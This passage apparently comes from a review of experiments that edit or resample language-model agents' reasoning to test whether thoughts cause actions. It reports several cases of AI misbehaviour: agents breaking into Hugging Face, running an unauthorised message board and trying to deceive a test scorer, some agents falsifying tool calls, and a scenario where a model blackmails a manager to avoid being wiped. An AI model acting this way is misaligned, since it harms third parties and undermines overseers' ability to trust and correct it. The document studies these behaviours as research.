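The more serious problem is that most of the repairs were only predicted to work. According to the main text, the system ran the corrected version only on the programming tasks. On the other three benchmarks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two web benchmarks. Leaving out the unclear cases, they confirmed 20 of 22 on SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 on MedBrowseComp, so the model's judgments were fairly accurate but somewhat too favourable.

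The model that wrote the corrections could also see the right answer, but was instructed not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the share of successful corrections on SealQA Hard fell from 62.6% to 41.4%, so some of those corrections may have included the answer without fixing the step. This objection doesn't apply to the programming tasks, where the system did run the corrections, because the share rose from 54.3% to 60.6% without the answer.

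A step can also get a score of 1 by luck, because one success in three replays is enough. If each replay had a 20% chance of success with the step's original text, at least one of three would succeed 49% of the time. Most repaired trajectories contained only one or two steps with a score of 1, which suggests that few of these scores were due to luck. However, the procedure doesn't measure the effect of luck, because it never replays from a step with the text unchanged.

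The paper also gives the scores a precision between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark. These figures are hard to interpret because a flag counts as correct if fixing the step in some way leads to success. That is also the condition for flagging the step, so the precision should be 1.

Even a perfect score of this kind shows only that replacing the step would have rescued the run. In the retail example, the thought would score 1 in both columns of the table, including the one where it did no harm. A failed run can also be repaired without finding a particular step. On the programming tasks, Self-Refine, which has the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer, repaired 80.3% of failures, almost twice as many as CausalFlow.

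*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent write the suspected step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This avoids inserting text written by another model that has seen the answer. But replaying an early step also gives the agent another chance at every later one, which can make the early step look more important than it was, so the method includes a rule to correct for this.

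*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) notes that its tests so far use only two artificial causal models. It also describes REFLECT, which inserts a repair message at a suspected step. As controls, REFLECT inserts a placebo message or puts the repair at the wrong step. CausalFlow would benefit from similar controls. *ReplayRCA* (2026) addresses the problem of predicted outcomes by scoring each diagnosis with a replay and a software check instead of a model judge.

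Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should restore the state at that point, change only that part of the history, and continue the run. This is still rare. They had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored an intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

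Restoring a state exactly is also harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random, and let a fixed program continue from each one. Copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots left out the position of the random-number generator that determined the tool failures. Once the researchers restored that as well, every copy matched the original run.

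The program's final result was the same in every run, so someone checking only the outcome would have missed the mismatch. The experiment didn't include a language model, so it is unknown whether such mismatches change what one does. They wouldn't affect the first part of the retail test, which samples only the agent's next message, but they could matter when the researcher continues the conversation and the agent uses its tools.

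### Inferring a motive

People also read trajectories to find out why an agent did something. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a large example. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated what the agents had been thinking. They had about 1,300 trajectories with the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

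METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it, rather than to steal the test's answers. The agents stated this aim in their reasoning and messages, and the attack grew out of group projects with the same aim.

The agents' behaviour also supports this conclusion. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, so they had little reason to steal them. As METR understands it, they could have got full marks by submitting these answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in a forbidden way, and they spent days looking for a way around this check. So much effort to evade a check that didn't exist is hard to explain unless the belief guided their actions.

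This is evidence that the agents' belief about the scorer influenced their actions, but not that their written thoughts did. The agents had read a paper about the test, which gave them the idea that the scorer would check their transcripts. The paper could have led them both to write about the scorer and to try to deceive it.

The group's motive may also differ from the motives of its individual agents. Agents that joined the attack often wrote that they wanted to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why they joined, but the investigation did not cover this question. The 700 participants are also not 700 independent pieces of evidence, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and they read each other's messages.

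METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the trajectories, which were too long for people to read in the time available. It warns that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. In about 7% of the trajectories, the agent had falsified tool calls, although the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents didn't seem to be trying to manipulate their reasoning.

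METR couldn't test the motive by intervening on the model behind the other 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted access to it. With access, researchers could restore the agents to the point just before they joined the attack, in a sealed copy of the environment, and tell half of them that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents were mainly trying to learn how to deceive the scorer, far fewer of that half should join than of the other half. To test the effect of the written thoughts separately, the researchers would leave the agents' information unchanged and resample the stated motive, as Macar and colleagues did in simulated blackmail scenarios.

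## Does the action change when the thought is replaced?

Researchers first replaced models' written reasoning in tests with exam questions, where the outcome was an answer and not an action.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote a few sentences of reasoning and then answered. The researchers changed the reasoning in four ways:

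- They cut it off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and let the original model write the rest again.
- They replaced all of it with dots.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model write the rest again.

In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. When the inserted mistake turned the 24% into 20%, the model worked out 6%, which wasn't one of the options. It then chose 4.67%, although the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%.

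The model relied on its reasoning much more for some questions than for others. Removing all the reasoning changed its answer on more than 60% of algebra problems, but on less than 10% of questions in three science sets. Without reasoning, the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right but only 28% of the algebra problems, so algebra had far more wrong answers that reasoning could change. Putting dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. This model therefore benefited from the content of its reasoning, not from extra computation or exact phrasing.

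Accuracy alone would not have shown how much some answers depended on the reasoning. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers were more sensitive to changes in the reasoning than on any other set except algebra. Reasoning changed many of the logic answers, but it made them worse about as often as it made them better.

An early study of agents seems to point the other way. In ReAct, a popular prompt format, an agent reads worked examples in which thoughts alternate with actions, and then does the same. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, changed the thoughts in these examples. Their agents played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and completed these percentages of the tasks:

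| Model | Original examples | Thoughts replaced by an uninformative phrase | Steps within thoughts reversed | Failed actions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 36.6 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the reasoning has minimal influence. But Claude completed 34 of 60 tasks with the original examples and 18 with the uninformative phrase. A more basic problem is that the experiment doesn't test whether an agent's own thought affects its next action. The researchers changed the thoughts in the examples, and each agent still wrote its own thoughts as it played, so the results show how much agents learn from the thoughts in an example. Success depended most on whether the examples showed the same kind of chore as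 the task. When both examples showed a different kind, no model completed more than 7% of the tasks.

### The file-lock study

Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the text that comes directly before the action. Their agent manages three log files and a file called report.txt. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It first sees a list of which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The agent sees which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. It can work that out from the opening list and the changes since, or use one of its eight turns to check.

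The main measure is

violation rate = attempts to move or delete a locked file / all such attempts

and it counts only files that haven't yet reached the archive.

The first experiment separates two things that an ordinary on–off comparison combines, writing a thought now and having earlier thoughts in the prompt:

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
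| Reasons at each turn, prompt keeps only earlier commands | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasons at each turn, prompt also keeps earlier notes | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Reasons at each turn, prompt keeps all earlier reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% |

The notes are short remarks the models write next to a command, after their main reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, writing new reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 points, and keeping the old reasoning lowered it by a further 0.5, which could be chance. The model completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so it didn't avoid violations by doing less.

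Old reasoning mattered more in episodes twice as long, where keeping all of it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Old notes also helped when the model had to act without new reasoning, as long as the notes were still correct. In 75 test cases, a note correctly described a log file as unlocked, but the researchers then had the background job lock the file. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the note was in its prompt and in 10 when it wasn't, so an earlier thought caused later violations. When the model reasoned again with the note still in its prompt, it moved the file in 21 cases.

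This still leaves open whether the content of the new reasoning matters. To test that, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model, put different texts before the command, and counted how many attempts were on locked files:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Dots, as many as the model's own reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
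| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The dots show that extra tokens alone don't help. Reasoning from another episode is just as fluent and concerns the same kind of task, so neither feature can explain the benefit. But the rates in this table can mislead, because the text also affects how often the agent tries to move a file at all. With reasoning from another episode, 82% of Qwen3-8B's attempts were on locked files instead of 49%, because its attempts on unlocked files fell from 22 to 5. The number of violations hardly changed.

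The state-table control gave the agent every fact it needed, but the agent still tried to move files that the table listed as locked. Qwen3-8B also almost stopped checking files (18 checks instead of 155) and made many more moves, so it committed more violations than with no text. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that the model's own reasoning, unlike the table, connects the locks to what the task allows.

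### Swapping the reasoning

The controls show that the model needs reasoning about its own situation. They don't show what it does when the reasoning and the situation disagree. For this, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of prompts that were identical except that the opening list called one log file locked in one version and unlocked in the other. Nothing later in the prompt mentioned that file's lock. The model wrote reasoning for each version, and the researchers then gave each version the reasoning written for the other. Qwen3-8B moved the file in this many of 114 pairs:

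| | Reasoning written for the locked version | Reasoning written for the unlocked version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says locked | 0 | 43 |
| Prompt says unlocked | At most 2 | 45 |

The agent followed the reasoning even though the original list was still in its prompt. Qwen3.5-9B did the same. The grid-world edits in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* support the same conclusion.

The effect on 43 of 114 pairs is close to the largest this reasoning could have had. Even when the file really was unlocked, the same reasoning led the agent to move it in only 45 pairs, because the agent often did something else first.

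The experiment also comes closer than most to showing that one thought caused one action. The models always picked the most likely next token, so random sampling could not explain a difference between the two runs. In each of the 43 pairs, the agent would not have moved the file at that turn if it had received the other reasoning.

The result was weaker for one model when the lock had changed during the episode. In a second set of pairs, the background job had flipped the file's lock once, so the agent had to combine the opening list with the announcement. The entries give the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file when it was now locked, and when it was now unlocked:

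| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, 122 pairs | Qwen3.5-9B, 303 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 / 4 | 98 / 13 |
| Own reasoning | 4 / 37 | 7 / 12 |
| Reasoning for the other version | 39 / 4 | 12 / 7 |

Qwen3-8B again followed the substituted reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the swap raised the moves of a locked file only from 7 to 12, probably because the two texts recommended much the same thing. Whichever prompt it had, the model moved the file in 12 pairs after reasoning written for the unlocked version and in 7 after reasoning written for the locked version. The small increase doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning, since its own reasoning had cut those moves from 98 to 7. A swap can only reveal the effect of differences between the two texts. In a comparison set without a flip, where the texts did lead to different actions, the swap made Qwen3.5-9B move the locked file in 155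 of 303 pairs.

Mouseli and Moayedi also tried a much smaller change, reversing only the explicit statements about the lock, so that "beta.log is locked" became "beta.log is unlocked". As a control, they put the same words in capitals. The reversal changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair across both models. One edited text contained the line "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone.

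The agent seems to act on the plan it reaches in its reasoning. In the taxonomy of Li and colleagues, the researchers had edited perception and kept the planning. The statements about the lock may still have had an influence, because such a statement could shape the plan as the model wrote its reasoning. The researchers made the edit only after the plan was complete. The plan is a mediator here, so leaving it in place blocks the main route by which the statement could affect the action. To test that route, a researcher would reverse the statement, delete everything after it, and let the model write the rest.

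The edit was also incomplete, because the rule for finding statements missed phrases such as "it's unlocked". For Qwen3-8B, changing "locked" to "unlocked" still raised the log-probability of moving the file, but only by 28% as much as the full swap did, which was too little to change the command.

These are small models from one developer in a very small environment. The pairs also exclude some prompts after which the original agent acted on the file in question, so they aren't a random sample of its decisions.

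### When thoughts shift the odds

Checking only whether the command changes is a coarse test, because a thought can make an action much more likely without making it the most likely one. In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities directly. Their ALFWorld agent, running on Llama-3.1-8B, had to heat an apple and put it in the bin. At one point, just after the agent had opened the microwave, they compared its action probabilities with no thought and with each of three different thoughts. Without a thought, the agent favoured heating the apple but gave some probability to other actions. A relevant thought raised the probability of suitable actions, and the other two, which contained wrong or conflicting information, raised the probability of unsuitable ones.

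Over all 134 tasks, Kim and colleagues measured the entropy of the agent's next action, −Σ P(*a*) log P(*a*), which is zero when one action has probability 1. It averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithms are natural, this is equivalent to choosing among about 3.4 equally likely actions without thoughts and 1.35 with them.

The drop shows that agents act more decisively after a thought, but not that different thoughts lead to different actions. Suppose the kettle agent always does what its thought proposes. If half of its thoughts propose a warning and half propose making the swap, the action depends entirely on the thought. If every thought proposes a warning, the action doesn't vary with the thought at all. The entropy after a thought is zero in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would sample many thoughts from one context and compute

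*I*(*A*; *T* | *o*) = *H*(*A* | *o*) − *H*(*A* | *o*, *T*)

This is the initial uncertainty about the action *A*, minus the average uncertainty that remains once the thought *T* is known. Both terms have to come from the agent that thinks. The figure of 1.23 comes from an agent that doesn't think, so subtracting 0.30 from it doesn't give this quantity.

Kim and colleagues also changed what the agent thought about. Instead of planning its next step, it had to describe its current state in relation to its goal. On ALFWorld, this raised the Llama-3.1-8B agent's success rate from 29.1% to 60.5%, compared with 21.6% when it didn't think. The GPT-4o agent improved from 85.1% to 93.3%. Because the agents thought in both conditions, the gain is better evidence about the effect of a thought's content than a comparison between thinking and not thinking would be. But the instruction and the example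 in the prompt changed too, and either could have affected the actions directly.

### Why some answers survive contradictory reasoning

Project Ariadne reports the opposite pattern. When Khanzadeh contradicted the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning, the final answer stayed the same on 92% of general knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but on only 20% of mathematics questions. In one case, Khanzadeh inserted a step denying that humans cause global warming, and the agent gave practically the same answer as before.

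The paper's conflicting sample sizes make the exact rates doubtful, but the difference between mathematics and the other subjects is plausible because it matches what Lanham and colleagues found with a different model. If a model learned in training who wrote a book, it can name the author without reasoning, so a false step in the reasoning need not change its answer, whereas it usually needs the intermediate results to multiply several numbers.

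Difficulty doesn't explain everything, because the two experiments also replaced different amounts of text. Khanzadeh's agent rewrote the later steps and could correct the false step as it did so. Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the whole text, including its conclusion, and let their agents write only a command afterwards, so the agents couldn't correct anything in writing. If Mouseli and Moayedi had changed one early sentence and let the agent continue, it might well have reread the opening list and left the locked file alone.

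The outcomes also differ. A factual question usually has one right answer, and a model trained on enough text will tend to reach it from almost any starting point. An agent choosing its next action often has several reasonable options, such as moving a file, checking it first, or dealing with another file, so even a small influence from a thought may change which one it picks. An experiment on answers may therefore underestimate how much thoughts affect actions. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* proposes editing the reasoning of tool-using agents while keeping the evidence fixed, then measuring whether that evidence supports the final answer. This measure may not show how the reasoning affects the tool calls.

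### Reading the last line

Even when changing the reasoning changes a model's answer, the model may have used very little of that reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems, most of which end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and introduced errors into different parts. Errors in the last third of the solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the answer line and repeated the test, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by 4 points.

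The model was mainly copying the answer from the last line, so the first test alone would wrongly suggest that the final reasoning steps matter most. Garcia confirmed the copying by pairing correct working with a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for a model with 14 billion parameters and about 1% for one with 32 billion, so large models may copy much less often, at least on school mathematics.

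Garcia recommends three checks for any study of this kind:

1. Ask the question without the reasoning. If the model does just as well, damaging the reasoning can't show which steps matter.
2. Record whether the reasoning states the answer, and where.
3. Damage every part of the reasoning in turn, not just one.

An agent's thought often ends with a plan, which is much like an answer line. When the kettle agent writes "So I will warn her first", the message that follows may depend on that sentence alone. The file-lock results fit this explanation. The full swap replaced the plan and redirected the agent, while the smaller edit kept the plan and had almost no effect. Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test the plan separately. They could do so by giving the agent the reasoning for one version with the closing plan from the other and checking which one the command follows.

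Even if the model followed the plan every time, the earlier reasoning might still matter. That reasoning can produce the last line, even if the model then acts on that line alone. Garcia's models read solutions that were already complete. When he checked models writing their own solutions, they had settled on the final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases.

### Text the model wouldn't have written

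Most of these experiments use off-policy edits, which insert text the model didn't write. If the model ignores or corrects this text because it looks out of place, the experiment will underestimate the effect of ordinary reasoning. Macar and colleagues found evidence of this. Inserted sentences changed decisions much less than sentences of similar meaning that the model had written itself.

Models mostly fail to recognise that someone has tampered with their reasoning, according to Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*. The researchers altered half of the reasoning texts of four large open models and asked the models which texts had been changed. Without a warning that changes were possible, the models did no better than guessing. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, and often not measurably so, even when the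 researchers had deleted the second half of a text. They were also no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

This makes it less likely that models knowingly discount edited reasoning. It doesn't show that they treat it as normal, because a model can pass over an odd sentence without being able to report that it did. When Napa and colleagues told the models that an irrelevant step had been inserted, the models found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one benchmark, but they almost never found a step that had been reworded or deleted. A model is therefore more likely to correct a blunt contradiction, like those in Project Ariadne, than text it wrote itself for a nearly identical prompt. This favours the file-lock swap, although the transplanted reasoning still contradicted one line of the prompt.

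### Changing hidden states instead of words

Another worry about text edits is that they leave a visible inconsistency, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model normally works. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with changes to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Each problem was a chain of two to six lookups among invented names, such as finding one person's teacher and then that teacher's neighbour. The model wrote the result of each lookup before giving its answer.

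For each step, the researchers prepared a version of the problem in which that lookup led to a different name, and worked out what the final answer would then be. They tested the step in two ways:

- In the text test, they replaced the name in the model's reasoning and let it continue.
- In the activation test, they left the name as it was, but replaced the activations for its tokens at one layer with those from the altered problem.

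A step counted as load-bearing only if changing it made the model give the predicted answer. This test is stricter than checking whether the answer changed, since an edit that merely confuses the model could also change the answer. In Qwen3-4B, text edits produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and activation changes in 76.9%. Changing activations at a random position produced it in about 11% of cases, and changing them after the model had answered never did.

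Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text tests overstate how far models rely on their stated steps. The two kinds of test differ by 11.4 points on the same steps, but this could also be because the activation test misses some effects. When they used it on the original fact in the prompt, which the answer certainly depended on, it produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases. Changing one layer also leaves the original name available to the layers before it.

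Changing the text is the better test of whether a written thought affects what the agent does next, because the thought is itself text. The activation test is more useful for finding where in the network the model reads the step. In Qwen3-4B, the effect was strongest in the early layers and had disappeared by layer 20 of 36.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's rate in the activation test fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that its reasoning becomes mere narration on harder problems. But lookup mistakes could explain part of the drop. After a change to an early step, the model must complete every later lookup correctly to reach the predicted answer, and a weak model makes more mistakes over six lookups than over two. Its results in the text test also fell, as expected if such mistakes were part of the cause.

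### What a changed or unchanged action shows

If replacing one thought with another changes the action, then something that differs between the two texts affects what the agent does in that context. When both texts have the same length and format, this is good evidence that the content of thinking matters. Showing that the agent needed its original thought requires comparing that thought with a neutral placeholder, as in the test for the retail case. Suppose the kettle agent warns the customer in 80 of 100 runs with its own thought, in 80 with the placeholder, and in 10 with the inserted thought "I have already warned her." The inserted thought clearly affects the agent, but these runs give no evidence that the agent needed its own thought.

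A replacement also changes several features of the thought at once, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them. Changing less at a time helps to separate the features, but the rest of the text is then more likely to convey the original conclusion, as happened when Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the statements about the lock.

An unchanged action is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the thought, but it may also have reached the same conclusion again from the prompt, corrected the edit in a later step, or found the original plan elsewhere in the text. Both thoughts may also have recommended the same action. Some measures of faithfulness don't rule out these possibilities. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one that replaces the reasoning with three dots and classes it as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This measure would class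 reasoning as unfaithful even when the model used it to reach the answer, if the model could also have given that answer without it.

A null result means more if the researcher first shows that another replacement changes the action in the same context, as the full swap did in the file-lock study. She should also let the model rewrite everything after the edited sentence and check whether the original idea returns. Even if the action stays the same in all of 100 randomly chosen contexts, the replacement could still change it in up to about 3% of similar contexts.

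## Do some kinds of thought matter more than others?

Swapping whole thoughts, as Mouseli and Moayedi did with their file-moving agents, shows that something in the text affects the action. It doesn't show which sentence is responsible, or whether other sentences of the same kind would have a similar effect. To find out, a researcher can measure how the odds of each action change with each sentence the model writes.

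### Resampling from one sentence

In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues developed this measurement for written solutions to mathematics problems, but it works the same way for an agent. For example, the third sentence of one of the kettle agent's thoughts might be "The rules allow one change per order."

1. Keep the context and the first three sentences, let the model continue 100 times, and count the actions. Say the agent warns the customer in 80 runs.
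2. Keep the context and only the first two sentences, and let the model continue 100 times. It now writes a new third sentence in each run.
3. Drop the runs in which the new sentence means nearly the same as the old one. Say 40 of them state the rule in other words. In the 60 runs that remain, the agent warns the customer 18 times.

Warnings follow 80% of the time with the sentence and 30% without it. Bogdan and colleagues turn this comparison into a score:

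importance(*S*ᵢ) = KL( p(*A*′ | *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ) ‖ p(*A*) )

*S*ᵢ is the original sentence and *T*ᵢ is the one the model writes in its place. *A* is the outcome with the original sentence and *A*′ the outcome after resampling, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) log(*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)), which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the example gives

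0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58

Without the third step, the sentence would look less important only because the model tends to write it again. If the agent also warns the customer in 32 of the 40 dropped runs, keeping those runs would raise the rate without the sentence to 50% and lower the score to 0.22.

The score doesn't show whether a sentence made warnings more or less common, so one that cut them from 70% to 20% would also score 0.58. For a choice between two actions, the difference of 50 percentage points is easier to read.

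Bogdan and colleagues convert sentences to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and treat two sentences as different in meaning if their similarity is below 0.8, the median similarity between original and resampled sentences in their data. A sentence and its negation can have similar embeddings, so this filter might discard a run in which the agent wrote "The rules allow more than one change", which is the contrast a researcher would want to keep.

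### Frequent sentences and influential ones

Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten hard problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. The researchers measured importance only up to the point where the model almost always gave the same answer.

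| Kind of sentence | Share of all sentences | Influence on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Active computation | 32.7% | Lower |
| Fact retrieval | 20.1% | Lower |
| Plan generation | 15.5% | Higher |
| Uncertainty management (doubts and backtracking) | 14.0% | Higher |
| Problem setup | 2.4% | Moderate to high |
| Final answer | 0.7% | Lowest |

The two remaining categories, checking earlier steps and drawing results together, make up the other 14.6%, and checking had little influence. More than half of the sentences calculate something or recall a fact, but the answer depends more on the less common sentences that set or question a plan. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

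In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts by multiplying five digits by four, which would give the wrong answer, 20. Its chance of ending with the right answer, 19, falls over several sentences, until it proposes in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal first. The chance then rises sharply, although the model hasn't yet calculated anything new.

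Bogdan and colleagues got a different ranking when they stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, again 100 times. On this measure, computation had the most influence. The model needs the number from a calculation to answer immediately, but if it has a plan and can keep thinking, it would usually do that calculation anyway. Forcing the kettle agent to act shows what it would do if it stopped thinking now. Someone who wants to change the agent's behaviour by changing a thought needs resampling, which shows what the agent is likely to do in the end.

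These averages still don't measure the effects of whole categories. When the model rewrites a computation, it usually writes another computation, so the score compares two computations. A rewritten plan often falls into another category, so the planning score comes closer to comparing a plan with no plan, which may be part of why it is higher. The categories also tend to occur at different points in a solution, and a sentence near the end has less text left to influence.

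Two other methods partly agree with the resampling. Bogdan and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text, and found that certain components focus on a few earlier sentences. In most of these sentences the model plans, expresses doubt or checks its work, although checking scored low in resampling. The researchers also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of 20 solutions, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. Some of the gap is expected, because blocking attention is meant to measure only a sentence's direct effect, whereas resampling also includes its indirect effects.

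### Ideas that come back

A model that doesn't write a sentence at one point may write it later. In the kettle example, the rule might appear later in 20 of the 60 runs that began with a different third sentence, and the agent might warn the customer in 16 of those. In the 40 runs where the rule never appears, it would warn her only twice. The 30% rate without the sentence combines these two groups, so using it for comparison understates how much the warning depends on the agent writing about the rule at all.

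Macar and colleagues deal with this by repeated resampling. Whenever a similar sentence reappears, they go back to that place and let the model continue again from there. The number of rounds a sentence survives is its *resilience*. They then calculate the same importance score, but use only runs in which nothing similar appears anywhere after the cut:

importance++(*S*ᵢ) = KL( p(*A*′ | *T*ⱼ ≉ *S*ᵢ for all *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ p(*A*) )

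Macar and colleagues applied both measures to an invented scenario where the model is an email assistant called Alex. From the company's messages, Alex learns that a manager named Kyle will wipe it at 5 pm, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. For each of four models (two Qwen models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1), they took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times at every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini judged the emails and sorted the sentences into categories such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning and self-preservation.

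Sentences that seem to state the motive for the blackmail, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was also negligible, at 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences scored higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations than to causes of the decision.

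The labelling doesn't seem to explain this result. GPT-4.1-mini had instructions to label even plans as self-preservation if they emphasised survival, which should have made the category look more influential.

If blackmail and restraint were equally likely, a score as low as 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about 3 percentage points. But two sets of 100 runs with no real difference would give an average score of about 0.01, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. So either the researchers pooled or smoothed their counts, or the outcome hardly varied at many of these points. If the outcome hardly varied, the sentences had no effect because the model was already almost certain to do one thing, and they might matter more where the outcome was less certain.

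The comparison with planning is also less informative than it looks. An agent that never writes anything like a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to send him a threat, so removing such plans will almost certainly change the outcome. The comparison also excludes runs in which the idea keeps returning until the procedure reaches its limit. On the simpler importance score, which only requires the idea to be absent from its original place, all the categories had about the same influence.

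A separate test supports the finding about self-preservation. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences about survival into the reasoning, the blackmail rate barely changed, whether they took the sentences from elsewhere or had the model write them in place.

Survival may still play a role even if a sentence about it has no effect. The prompt tells Alex to consider "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals", and this instruction stays in the context however often the researchers remove the thought. The prospect of the wipe could lead the model to plan blackmail even if no sentence gives the wipe as a reason. Macar and colleagues say that their result is not definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models.

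### Handwritten and resampled sentences

The same experiments compared ways of adding a new idea to a thought. Macar and colleagues wanted sentences that might deter the model from blackmail or, in another scenario, whistleblowing, for example by raising a doubt or an ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from a different model or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept one that expressed the intended idea.

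The sentences from outside mostly had near-zero effects on the final decision. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. The researchers first inserted sentences at the five most influential positions in each text, and they found a similar pattern at random positions.

They also examined the 128 characters after each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence or changed its plan. The entries give the percentages for each, and the rest are cases in which the model acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan:

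| Source of the sentence | Blackmail, ignored / plan changed | Whistleblowing, ignored / plan changed | Mathematics, ignored / plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 / 64.7 | 14.0 / 78.5 | 9.2 / 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 / 64.2 | 25.7 / 70.5 | 24.2 / 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 / 62.0 | 17.8 / 77.8 | 22.5 / 48.6 |
| Resampled in place | 11.4 / 67.4 | 7.1 / 87.4 | 32.3 / 55.1 |

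In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones but had much less effect on the final decision. This suggests that the model often followed the inserted sentence briefly, then returned to its earlier plan. In slides from 2026, Macar and colleagues explain that the model overwrites or ignores such text as if it were "not me" or "not relevant".

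On mathematics problems, however, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than resampled ones. So handwritten edits don't always understate the influence of reasoning, and a researcher would have to check this for each type of task.

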